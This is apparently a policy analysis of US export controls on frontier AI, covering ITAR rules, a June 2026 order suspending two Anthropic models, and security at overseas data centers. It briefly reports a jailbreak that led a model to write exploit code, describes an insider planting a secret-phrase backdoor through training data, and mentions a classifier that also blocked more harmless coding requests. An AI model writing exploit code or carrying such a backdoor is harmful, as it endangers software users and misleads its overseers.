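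On November 19, 2026, a new BIS rule removed both ECCN 4E091 and the provision on weights produced abroad, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule kept the worldwide reach of a similar provision for advanced computing items, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), but that provision covers chips and servers, not the models people train on them.

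| Asset | Position in December 2026 | License for an export to a British office |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model weights | No entry of their own on the control list | Normally none |
| Training code and methods | No entry specific to frontier AI | Normally none |
| Published papers and openly released weights | Outside the EAR | None |
| Technology for making advanced AI chips | On the control list | A license or an exception may be necessary |
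| Model outputs | Depends on the information in each output | Normally none, but possible for weapons and other listed technology |

BIS can change how export rules apply to a single developer's model weights by letter, as it did for Anthropic in June 2026. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests that BIS could also publish an entry in the 0Y521 series, a category for items it has not yet classified permanently. Developers would then know which technical features bring a model under control before giving a London team access to it.

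### Whether a model's outputs are exports

Removing the weights entry left open what a London researcher may do with an unreleased model that runs in California. Khawam and Schnabel argue in an earlier Just Security article that a model's outputs, such as code for a missile guidance system or schematics for an advanced radar component, can be controlled whatever the status of its weights. Export law controls technical information because of its content, so it should not matter whether an engineer or a model wrote it.

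The argument is strongest for unreleased models, which usually have fewer safeguards than the public version. A British evaluator in London might test whether such a model can help with a chemical weapon. If the answer contains controlled technology, sending it from an American server to Britain is an export. If a Brazilian colleague also reads the answer, that may be a deemed reexport. Neither can know in advance whether a license is necessary, because the controlled information may not exist until the model generates it.

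Lawfare applies similar reasoning to outputs that might enable cyberattacks. The definition of technology limits this reasoning. Mayer Brown points out that the export control statute covers information "necessary" to develop, produce or use an item, whereas the EAR use "required." The EAR define "required" narrowly, as the part of the information that is peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled level of performance. Specific parameters for a controlled engine might meet that definition, but a general explanation of rocket engines would not, so most of a researcher's exchanges with a model would never raise an export control question.

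Companies that do not consider remote access an export rely mainly on three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. In January 2009, BIS (2009) concluded that renting out computing capacity over the internet is outside the EAR because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The 2011 opinion dealt with cloud computing and deemed exports. BIS (2014) then addressed programs that customers use in the cloud without downloading them. According to DeButts (2014), this opinion completed the guidance on how providers could serve users abroad without export authorization.

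An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog gives another reason to think that using a model does not release what is inside it. The EAR exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay argues by analogy that access to a model should not count as a release just because a user could train an imitation on its answers.

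These arguments are good against the claim that access to a model is itself an export. They are weaker against Khawam and Schnabel, who are concerned with the information the model returns. Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) notes that BIS gave examples of cloud arrangements that would be exports, including sending controlled technology to or from the cloud. A model's answer containing controlled radar data looks much like that example. BIS generally made the user responsible for complying, and in 2009 the user supplied the data. With a language model, the developer's system produces the information, so it is less clear who the exporter is. This may hardly matter for a developer's own London staff, because user and provider belong to the same corporate group.

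The opinions also give limited protection. They address a narrow range of situations, as Nixon Peabody (2011) observed of the earlier two, and all three predate commercial language models. BIS still has them on its website, but the November 2026 rule departs from their reasoning for advanced chips by restricting data centers that provide large amounts of computing capacity to Chinese companies. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS clear authority over remote access, has not become law. Mayer Brown takes the bill as evidence that BIS currently lacks this authority.

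A developer with a cautious legal department could let its London staff use an unreleased model for ordinary research and reserve weapons-related tests for people who could lawfully receive the likely answers. Just Security recommends much the same for foreign staff in the United States. This restriction would hamper British evaluators more than the small number of tests suggests, because their job is to find dangerous abilities before release.

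### The stricter path for military work

The State Department's rules for military items, the ITAR, apply to far fewer AI projects but are harder to satisfy. A general-purpose model does not become a military item just because soldiers use it, but the data used to adapt it may be one. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* warns that a training set, whatever its file format, may be controlled technical data if it reflects the performance of listed weapons, contains targeting parameters or includes simulations of controlled missions.

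The ITAR controls assistance as well as information. Its definition of an export, in *22 C.F.R. § 120.50*, includes performing a defense service for a foreign person, in the United States or abroad. A defense service can be help with designing, developing or repairing a military item. An American engineer who helps the London subsidiary fix a targeting model may therefore need approval even if she sends no files. Part 124 of the ITAR applies this rule even when everything she tells them is already public, so using only public information does not avoid the approval requirement as it can under the EAR.

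The usual form of approval for continuing joint work is a technical assistance agreement, a contract between the American company and its foreign partners that the State Department must approve before it takes effect. A developer would have to sign one even with its own British subsidiary. The agreement describes the military item, the information and help the parties will exchange, how long the work will last and the countries where it may take place. It must also include clauses that restrict passing the information on. The partners generally need an approved amendment before they widen the project or add a company.

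The ITAR also have a stricter nationality test than the EAR. Under the EAR, only a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency counts. Under the ITAR, a release counts as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency, as Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains. A researcher in London who was born a Chinese citizen and later became British is treated as only British under the EAR, but as both Chinese and British under the ITAR.

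Once the State Department has authorized the London subsidiary to receive unclassified technical data, section 126.18 of the ITAR lets the subsidiary share it with regular employees who are dual nationals or third-country nationals, without a separate approval for each. The sharing must take place inside the country where the company operates and within the scope of the original authorization. Each employee needs either a host-government clearance or screening for substantive contacts with restricted countries. The screening is the same kind used under the EAR, but it covers the countries on the State Department's own list. BIS modeled its exemption on this one, so a company could run a single screening program for both.

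A Chinese citizen in London could thus, in principle, receive ITAR data if she had few remaining ties to China. In San Francisco, her employer would have to apply for a license, and Just Security notes that the State Department has a policy of denying such licenses for Chinese nationals. The difference exists because section 126.18 lets an authorized foreign company judge its own employees. It would be an odd basis for deciding where to put a research team, and Washington might close the gap after a developer had relied on it.

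The section does not cover work that leaves the authorized project. If the London team discovers a better way to adapt models while working on the targeting system and wants to use it in a commercial product, it needs the State Department's written approval to use the technical data for that new purpose or pass it to another company, unless the agreement already allows it. The ITAR also have no equivalent of the 25 percent rule, so a small amount of controlled data can bring a much larger product under control. It is unsettled whether a model's weights still contain the technical data it was trained on. A careful developer would keep the version trained on that data separate from everything else.

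Exemptions for Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia can remove the need for some export approvals. They apply only to particular transfers and users, so a developer could not assume that its whole London office qualified.

### License times and the pace of research

The official time limits for processing export licenses are reasonable for aircraft parts but slow for AI research. Section 750.4 of the EAR requires the government to resolve a license application, or refer it to the president, within 90 calendar days, not counting some delays, such as the time an applicant takes to answer questions. For ITAR licenses, a 2008 presidential directive set a target of 60 days, with exceptions for cases such as those requiring notice to Congress. Many applications take less time, but a team that starts a new training run every week would start about a dozen before a 90-day review ended.

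Licenses are also tied to individual people and projects. Just Security explains that an application for a deemed export covers one foreign person, includes a resume and may lead to a license with security conditions. The employee must stay away from the controlled work while the application is pending. The ordinary export to London is easier in this respect, because one license can cover the subsidiary and the company can then rely on the exemptions for its staff. But that license covers a described technology and use, and researchers often cannot describe an experiment's result before they run it.

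A broad license could solve part of this problem by covering the training code for a named family of models over several years. The London team could then change the code daily without applying again, but BIS could not review each improvement, including the one that turned out to matter most. A narrow license would give BIS more control, but the team would have to stop whenever its research went beyond what the license described.

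Shared tools would also have to change. AI researchers usually have access to a common code repository, a chat system and a dashboard that shows everyone's experiments. If one folder became controlled, the company would need to know the nationality and location of everyone with access to it, and would have to keep the folder's contents out of the chat. A JD Supra article lists debugging sessions and design discussions over Zoom among the ways to release technology by accident. Defense contractors handle this with technology control plans, but their engineers, unlike AI researchers, seldom expect to read every other team's work in progress.

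A new control's effect on a London team would depend mainly on whether it exempted allied countries. If BIS again listed model weights or training methods but allowed their export to Britain without a license, the team could keep working, and the company would mainly have to screen staff from outside the partner countries. If BIS required a license for every destination, the team would have to stop work on the model until BIS approved an application.

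## The June 2026 export order to Anthropic

The Commerce Department's June 2026 order on two of Anthropic's models lasted 18 days and made no exception for allied countries or the company's own foreign staff. It is the closest any government has come to testing a nationality-based security rule on a frontier developer. The test is imperfect because the officials behind the order feared what users might do with the models, while a defense-style regime is mainly meant to stop theft.

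### The letter and the shutdown

On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was available to the general public and had strong protections against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer protections, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, its program for organizations that use AI to find and fix flaws in important software. A week before the release, Anthropic had announced that it was adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to the program (Bellan, 2026, *Anthropic scales Claude Mythos to critical infrastructure in 15+ countries*).

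Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing capacity, then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned the administration about it on Thursday, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*.

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. It was an is-informed letter, which BIS uses to tell one company that a particular transaction needs a license. Such letters take effect immediately, without a public rule. Anthropic had to apply for a license before any export, reexport or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located," according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).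 PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the letter also threatened criminal charges.

Americans in the United States could lawfully have kept using both models. Anthropic turned them off for everyone that night because, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An email address and a credit card don't show a person's citizenship, and a business customer would also have had to check its own employees.

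The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that the company refused. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the company's "recklessness." Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, says that the letter did not explain the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

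Anthropic later tested several weaker models, including one from OpenAI, and reported that they could find the same vulnerabilities. The company stood to benefit from that result. But if the result is correct, the order cut foreign users off from a capability they could still get elsewhere.

### From nationality to a list of partners

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which ended the Mythos 5 license requirement for organizations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), which reports from a copy. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. The approved organizations were American and operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by DW.

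So after two weeks the government had dropped nationality as its test for these users. A Brazilian engineer at an approved American power company could use Mythos 5 because her employer was on the list. An approved organization can be held responsible for its staff, and the developer has to check only the organization's name.

The published sentences of the two letters, read literally, treated people as follows.

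| Person | June 12 letter, both models | After June 26, Mythos 5 | After June 26, Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American at Anthropic in California | No license | No license | No license |
| Engineer on a work visa at Anthropic in California | License | No license | License |
| British engineer at Anthropic in London | License | Probably no license | License |
| American engineer at Anthropic in London | License | Unclear | License |
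| Foreign employee of a listed organization | License | No license | License |
| Canadian customer not on the list | License | License | License |

For four days, Anthropic's foreign engineers could lawfully use the version with fewer safeguards but not the one with more. The two London rows are uncertain because the exemption covered "Anthropic's foreign national employees" and did not mention subsidiaries. A British engineer in London may work for a separate British company. An American in London is not a foreign national, although sending her the model is still an export. Officials probably meant to exempt both. A permanent rule would have to exempt them explicitly, since foreign subsidiaries employ many of the people it would affect.

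Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests than before.

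Anthropic also made broader promises to give government evaluators earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, assign staff to work with them, tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and set aside computing capacity for government research. None of these commitments concerns the nationality of its staff or the security of its foreign offices.

Foreign members of Project Glasswing had to wait longer. When the controls ended, Anthropic no longer needed a license, but it restored Mythos 5 only to the American organizations approved on June 26 and said it was still coordinating with the government on access for other domestic and international partners. OpenAI had already accepted a similar arrangement without receiving a letter. Mayer Brown notes that on June 26 the company released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners at the government's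 request.

### Anthropic's foreign staff

Little is known about the order's effect inside the company. Just Security reports that Anthropic stopped its foreign employees from using the two models. Financial Express' *Claude Fable’s Indian origin CTO and CPO legally locked out* says the company had not commented on internal access. Its account of which senior staff the order affected is a guess based on their national origins, which is unreliable because a US permanent resident is not a foreign person under export law.

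No published account appears to cover Anthropic's offices in London, Zurich, Dublin or Tokyo, so it is unknown whether researchers there lost days of work, moved to other projects or noticed much difference.

The order was probably less disruptive for Anthropic's overseas staff than a general rule would have been. It covered only two finished models, so a researcher in Zurich could presumably keep working with an older model or on a future one. The jobs most clearly at risk were those that required Fable 5 itself, including repairing its safeguards. Under the June 12 letter, only Americans and permanent residents inside the United States could use the model for that repair without a license. Rozenshtein warned at the time that a control on staff access might bar some of the people needed to fix the problem. Anthropic finished the repair within about two weeks, but nobody outside the company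 knows whether the restriction slowed the work.

The letter required a license for every destination outside the United States, so nationality mattered only inside the country. Sorting employees by nationality should have been easier than sorting customers, because American employers must check every new employee's right to work and already hold much of the necessary information. A nationality rule limited to laboratory staff would therefore be more workable than the June export order was for millions of users. Just Security, citing The Information, recounts that administration officials had floated barring foreign employees of US laboratories from frontier models, but industry objections kept the idea out of the June executive order.

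### The legal grounds

The letter cited two sources of authority. One was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that a controlled item will go to a military-intelligence user, or be put to a military-intelligence use, in certain countries, including China and Russia.

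Lawyers doubted that these grounds could support such a broad order. Section 744.22 is about particular countries, but the license requirement covered every foreign person worldwide. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for its fears about foreign military intelligence, but called a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent." Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

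In a letter of June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick a dozen questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether his department had gone through the interagency process and public notice that they said Section 4817 requires before it identifies an emerging technology. They also asked whether other models had the same capability, what Anthropic would have to do to end the order, and whether other developers would get similar letters. They wanted answers by June 26. Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic was dated the same day.

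The order was also new in what it treated as an export. Earlier AI controls had covered chips and, on paper, model weights. The June order covered the model itself and treated remote use as a release of technology, despite BIS's earlier opinions on cloud services. It also departed from recent practice by covering deemed exports. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, told ChinaTalk that the Biden administration had generally exempted its controls on emerging technology from the deemed-export rule because it worried about the effect on American business.

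Another possible defense, described as plausible in the Harvard Law Review essay, is the EAR's exclusion for published software. The argument would be stronger for Fable 5, which anyone could use, than for Mythos 5, which only selected partners had. However, using a program over the internet is different from receiving a copy of it.

These objections mostly help customers. Rozenshtein thinks export law fits weights best, because they are the technology itself, and direct access to them is probably a release, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. Customers never receive the weights, but some researchers work with them directly. An order limited to weights would therefore be easier to defend in court than the June order, and it would burden almost only foreign staff in California and research offices abroad.

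### A lawsuit without a ruling

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, and did not challenge it in court before it ended, although the company was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate decision to label it a supply-chain risk. The challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, which sued in federal court in Washington on June 23. Legion is an American company that makes litigation software and had employees in Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), it claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to building and running its platform.

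Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signaled that it would also seek an injunction, as The Next Web (2026) reported. It mainly argued that Commerce had exceeded the powers Congress gave it. It also argued that Fable and its outputs are informational materials, which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions. That protection is in the sanctions statute, not the statute behind the EAR, so this second argument was harder to win.

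The controls ended a week after Legion filed its case, and Legion dropped the case once access had returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. The court does not appear to have ruled on whether a model is controlled technology or whether using one is an export. A short order is hard to test in court because the government can lift it before a judge reaches the merits, and a developer that needs official goodwill for its next release has good reason to settle.

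### Reactions among allies

The June 12 letter applied the same restrictions to a hospital in Manchester as to a military laboratory in Beijing, and it also covered allied governments. The UK's AI Security Institute had joined American officials and private groups in testing Fable 5's safeguards before release. After June 12, Anthropic would have needed a license to let the institute test them again. In its account of the repair, the company mentions American government testers but no British ones.

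The British government reportedly asked the US government for an exemption, but denied doing so. Either account is awkward for Britain, because asking would have shown how much it depended on a decision it had no part in, and not asking would have left British organizations waiting for access that American ones were already regaining. President Emmanuel Macron publicly criticized the order at the G7 summit, which France hosted that month.

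In the European Union, part of the debate was about whether the United States had used a "kill switch" against European users. Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, rejects this view in *The Anthropic episode*. He accepts that the order may have been misguided or disproportionate but argues that it was not a deliberate move against Europe or any other ally.

The evidence supports him on intent. The order followed a complaint about a jailbreak, and it applied to foreigners in California as much as to those in Paris. But allied governments that plan their cyber defenses around an American model also have to consider the effect. They lost access overnight because of a dispute in which they had no part. The first exemption then went to American organizations, even though Anthropic had been recruiting partners in more than 15 countries. These events are a better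 argument for guaranteeing allies access than any theory about a plot against Europe.

### The threat of another order

Eighteen days was too short to show whether a nationality rule would cause researchers to leave a company or the company to close an office. People could wait for the order to end and use other models in the meantime. Under a permanent rule, the company would have time to build nationality checks and apply for licenses, so another worldwide shutdown would be less likely. But its foreign staff would have to decide whether to stay.

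The order is a poor guide to how the government would treat other developers. Rozenshtein wrote in June that officials reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department had already blacklisted Anthropic, celebrated the order, which made it look more like part of that dispute. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) cites the 18-day shutdown as a reason to create options between inaction and a complete halt.

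By October at least one senior official saw the episode as a success. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is a vice chair of the president's Super Intelligence Force and handles the government's relations with AI laboratories. The day after the group's first full meeting, an interviewer from The Information asked him whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, and he said they were (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He cited past limits on encryption exports and on foreign nationals' use of technology, and said that Anthropic had come under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull back a jailbroken model.

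The Information's headline, *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, makes this sound like a firmer threat than the exchange Stan describes. Michael does not run BIS, so he could not send such a letter himself. But he described export controls as a way to secure a company's cooperation, which is a different purpose from keeping a dangerous item out of the wrong hands. A London office can prepare for a security rule by screening staff and separating files, but it has no comparable way to prepare for a penalty that depends on its parent company's relations with Washington.

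## Data centers hosted by partner countries

When a developer runs a model in a partner-hosted data center, it keeps a copy of the model's weights in a building that someone else controls. US rules specify in detail which chips may go into such a building but set almost no standard for protecting the weights inside it.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), the first paper of a nine-month project, groups the risks into theft (including copying, sabotage and hidden access), jurisdiction (the host government's legal powers over the site), dependency and physical attack. Because data centers are expensive and slow to replace, a host could use dependency on them as leverage in a later dispute. The paper compares this to the reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, although it describes AI data centers as unlikely to become as concentrated.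 It does not yet estimate how likely any of these risks is. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, helps fund the project, and Google builds data centers in many countries.

### Who controls each layer

A hosted data center usually has several owners and operators. Khazna, a G42 company, is developing Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI and other partners, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE* lists OpenAI and Oracle as joint operators, Nvidia as the supplier of the AI systems and Cisco as the supplier of network equipment. G42 probably owns the chips, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026), a profile based on satellite images and company statements.

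| Layer | Who controls it at Stargate UAE | What the holder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Land and power | Emirati authorities | Cut the electricity, close the roads or take over the site |
| Building | Khazna | Decide who enters; reach the cables, cooling and server racks |
| Chips | Probably G42 | Move the hardware or give it to another user, within US export rules |
| Operation | OpenAI and Oracle | Run the servers and hold the administrator accounts |
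| Software | OpenAI and its suppliers | Send updates, including harmful ones if an attacker has compromised a supplier |
| Weights | OpenAI | Choose which models to place there, and withhold the keys that decrypt them |

OpenAI's control of the model weights depends partly on Khazna's control of physical access to the servers, because an administrator in California can lock an account in Abu Dhabi within seconds but cannot stop a technician there from opening a server. The Emirati state would also be closely involved whoever owned the building, because the planned campus, at full capacity, could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

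Other projects divide the layers differently. The Emirati telecommunications company du is building a large data center with Microsoft as its main tenant, according to Khaleej Times' *AI adoption and AI transformation creating very strong demand for cloud adoption* (2026). The American company would presumably control the servers and everything running on them, while du kept the building.

The host country has its own security concerns, including some about the Americans. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the UAE government's head of cyber security, wants operators to secure data centers as "sovereign assets," with protection that extends to every vendor with remote access (Khaleej Times, *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach*, 2026). That includes an American operator that manages servers from abroad, so the Emirati government might want to monitor the connection the developer uses to keep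 control of its model.

### Serving, training and research

The best reason to have a foreign site is for serving, which means answering customers' requests, because answers arrive faster from a nearby server. A site used for serving holds at least one full copy of a released model, along with whatever users type into it. A thief could run a stolen copy without the developer's safeguards. That loss would be serious but limited, since the developer usually has a better model in preparation. If the site fails, the developer can send requests elsewhere, provided it has spare capacity, and users wait a little longer.

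A training site holds much more, including the newest model, saved copies from each stage of training, and the code and data that produced them. An insider could also tamper with the model, for instance by adding data that trains it to behave normally until a secret phrase appears in its input. The developer might release the altered model without noticing. A power cut or a missile would stop the training run, and few developers have a second cluster large enough to continue it. But training does not have to be near users, as Brookings points out, so a developer needs another reason to do it abroad, such as cheap energy, foreign investment or a shortage of power at home.

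Research involves many smaller experiments, and knowing which ideas worked and which failed could save a rival years of trial and error. Researchers also use unreleased models to write code and generate data, so the latest weights may be on the same servers. Brookings therefore treats computing for research as part of frontier development, with much the same risks as training.

Converge Digest's list of planned uses for Stargate UAE starts with fast responses to users, followed by scientific discovery. A site that only serves released models would keep OpenAI's most valuable secrets out of Abu Dhabi. But the same chips can train models, and a developer short of capacity would be tempted to use them for training.

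The type of attacker matters as much as the type of work. An intruder who breaks in over the internet must send the model's weights out over the network, and a frontier model's weights are large. If they take up 2 terabytes and the site can send out no more than 1 megabyte a second, copying them would take about 23 days, which gives the developer time to notice. A busy site would need a higher limit, which would make the theft faster. The limit would not stop an insider who carried out the drives or a host that copied them inside the building.

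### Encrypted storage and confidential computing

Section 734.18 of the EAR exempts end-to-end encrypted technology from export law, which helps a developer that only wants to store a model abroad. The encryption must meet a federal standard, FIPS 140-2, or be equally effective, and no third party may have the means to decrypt the data. A host that has the encrypted file but no key has therefore not received an export, even if it copies the file.

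Running a model is different because ordinary processors cannot work on encrypted weights, so the server abroad must receive the key and decrypt the weights into its memory. Section 734.18 covers sending, taking and storing data, but has no provision for computing with it. A cautious developer would therefore treat weights that it runs in Abu Dhabi as an export. Most such exports need no license now that BIS has removed the entry for weights from its control list. However, the June 2026 letter to Anthropic required a license for any destination in the world, and an order with the same terms would cover copying a model to a foreign server.

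Confidential computing tries to protect the weights while they are in use. The chip sends the developer a statement of what it is and what software it is running, signed with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. The developer's server, which can be in the United States, checks the statement and releases the decryption key only if everything matches. The weights then become readable only inside a protected part of the hardware, where even the data center's administrators cannot see them. Nvidia has offered this feature since the H100, a data center chip that it announced in 2022.

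A developer could argue that no foreign person receives weights protected in this way. The argument is reasonable, but section 734.18 does not mention confidential computing, and BIS does not appear to have published an opinion that accepts it.

The protection is also weakest against people who control the building. In October 2025, American university researchers used a device costing under $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted the keys that Intel processors use to prove they are running in protected mode, and could then defeat the corresponding check for Nvidia chips. They also recovered signing keys from software running inside the protected area on AMD machines. Chipmakers generally do not promise to stop attackers with this kind of physical access. A hostile host could spend months installing such a device, which a burglar would struggle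 to install unnoticed.

A US-controlled operator reduces the number of people with access to the servers. It can hire and vet the administrators, keep their accounts under American management and require two people to approve any change. But it would still depend on local electricians, cooling engineers and guards, and its own staff in Abu Dhabi would be subject to Emirati law.

Inspections can address some of the remaining risks. Before a server is switched on, inspectors could compare its parts with the manufacturer's records and seal the case, then return unannounced to check the seals. The host would have to agree to these visits. BIS already has an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities to monitor trade in sensitive American goods. This work helps detect missing chips, but it does not reveal whether someone has copied the model weights.

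Even if all these measures worked, the host could turn off the power, bar the Americans from the site and keep the hardware. The developer's last defense would be to withhold the decryption keys, which would leave the host with many advanced chips but not the developer's model.

### Quotas and security conditions in the earlier rules

In October 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created its first authorization specifically for foreign data centers in *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). An approved operator could receive advanced chips without a separate license for each shipment. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), BIS could ask the operator for detailed information about its customers and security, and the host government had to give assurances that the technology would be safe.

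Three months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, built a worldwide system around that idea. As Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains, the rule required a license to export advanced chips to any country and sorted countries into tiers with different exceptions. The top tier had 18 close partners, including Britain, Norway and Japan, which could get chips with few limits. Countries under a US arms embargo were in the bottom tier and could expect refusals. Most other countries were in the middle tier and had quotas, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia and even some NATO members, such as Poland and Portugal.

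The basic quota for a middle-tier country was the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips through 2027. Data center companies could avoid it by obtaining one of two authorizations. A national authorization allowed a company to build in one country, up to a separate limit that rose over time. A universal authorization allowed companies from the top tier, including American ones, to build in many countries if they kept most of their capacity in top-tier countries. An American company had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and at least three-quarters in the United States and other top-tier countries combined. It could place no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country.

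A project the size of Stargate UAE would have had difficulty meeting the 7 percent limit. Epoch AI projects that Stargate UAE's first phase will provide computing power equal to 253,000 H100s. A company would have needed at least 3.6 million H100-equivalents worldwide before it could place that much in Abu Dhabi under a universal authorization.

Authorized companies also had to meet security conditions for their networks, buildings, staff and suppliers. These included the FedRAMP High standard, which the US government uses for its most sensitive unclassified cloud services. The smaller exceptions had few such conditions, but suppliers had to notify BIS, according to JD Supra, before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, which is about 200 H100s.

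The Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, is the closest the United States has come to a public security standard for American AI capacity abroad. When BIS rescinded the rule in November 2026, it also removed the data center authorization, according to National Law Review (2026). The older program for approved end users remains in place, and BIS can still write security conditions into individual licenses, but companies cannot look up those conditions in advance.

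### The rule of November 19, 2026

The replacement rule mainly concerns who rents the chips. It is meant to prevent companies from evading chip restrictions through data centers in third countries, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Before the rule, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could often rent them in Southeast Asia, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. The law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows BIS's earlier position on cloud services but does not entirely reverse it.

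The new section 744.24 of the EAR applies in every country, including close allies. A company needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center if it knows that the center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies that are based, or have a parent company, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.

TPP, or total processing performance, multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. The fastest standard version of the H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, and it would take about 758 of them to reach the threshold of 12 million. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar figure from TechCrunch, about 750. Newer chips are faster, so fewer are needed. Nvidia's B200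 has a TPP of about 36,000, so it would take about 333.

A cluster of 758 H100s is small for a frontier developer. Running for three months at 40 percent of peak speed, it would perform about 5 × 10^24 operations, roughly a twentieth of the Diffusion Rule's 10^26 threshold for controlling a model's weights. It would make up 0.3 percent of the projected capacity of Stargate UAE's first phase.

The rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centers" that share resources or work, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading Chinese customers over several buildings. The rule also applies to chips that are already installed. Morrison Foerster notes that an operator that later starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold needs a license, even if it took no part in the original export. Operators that provided such services before the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to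 get a license. The rule exempts computing power used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers.

This affects an American developer even if it has no Chinese customers, because it may share a data center with companies that do. Exporters must obtain information on how the data center checks its customers and who owns those customers. If the operator won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about a prohibited use, according to Holland & Knight. A developer's next delivery of chips could therefore depend on its host's other tenants. The developer's own customers may also matter, because Holland & Knight reads the preamble as covering a customer from outside the embargoed countries that uses the data center to train models for a Chinese company or provide models to one. It is unclear how BIS would measure the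 computing power behind an ordinary subscription.

The rule also adds license requirements for particular countries.

| Destination | License for advanced AI chips in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Close allies such as Norway and Britain | Normally none |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Required, except for US-headquartered recipients |
| United Arab Emirates | Required, except for approved recipients |
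| Saudi Arabia | Required |
| A data center in any country that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP | Required |

BIS chose Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it sees a high risk that buyers there will pass chips on to China. The secretary of commerce can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. The exception for US-headquartered companies covers their subsidiaries, so an American developer can still build in Malaysia without a license. In return, the supplier must report to BIS every month who received the chips, where they went, and the model and quantity. According to National Law Review, the exception applies when either the consignee or the end user is American. If so, a Malaysian company might be able to buy chips without a license to host an American developer.

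None of these provisions sets security requirements for storing a model, so a developer could comply with all of them while keeping its weights unencrypted in rented data center space.

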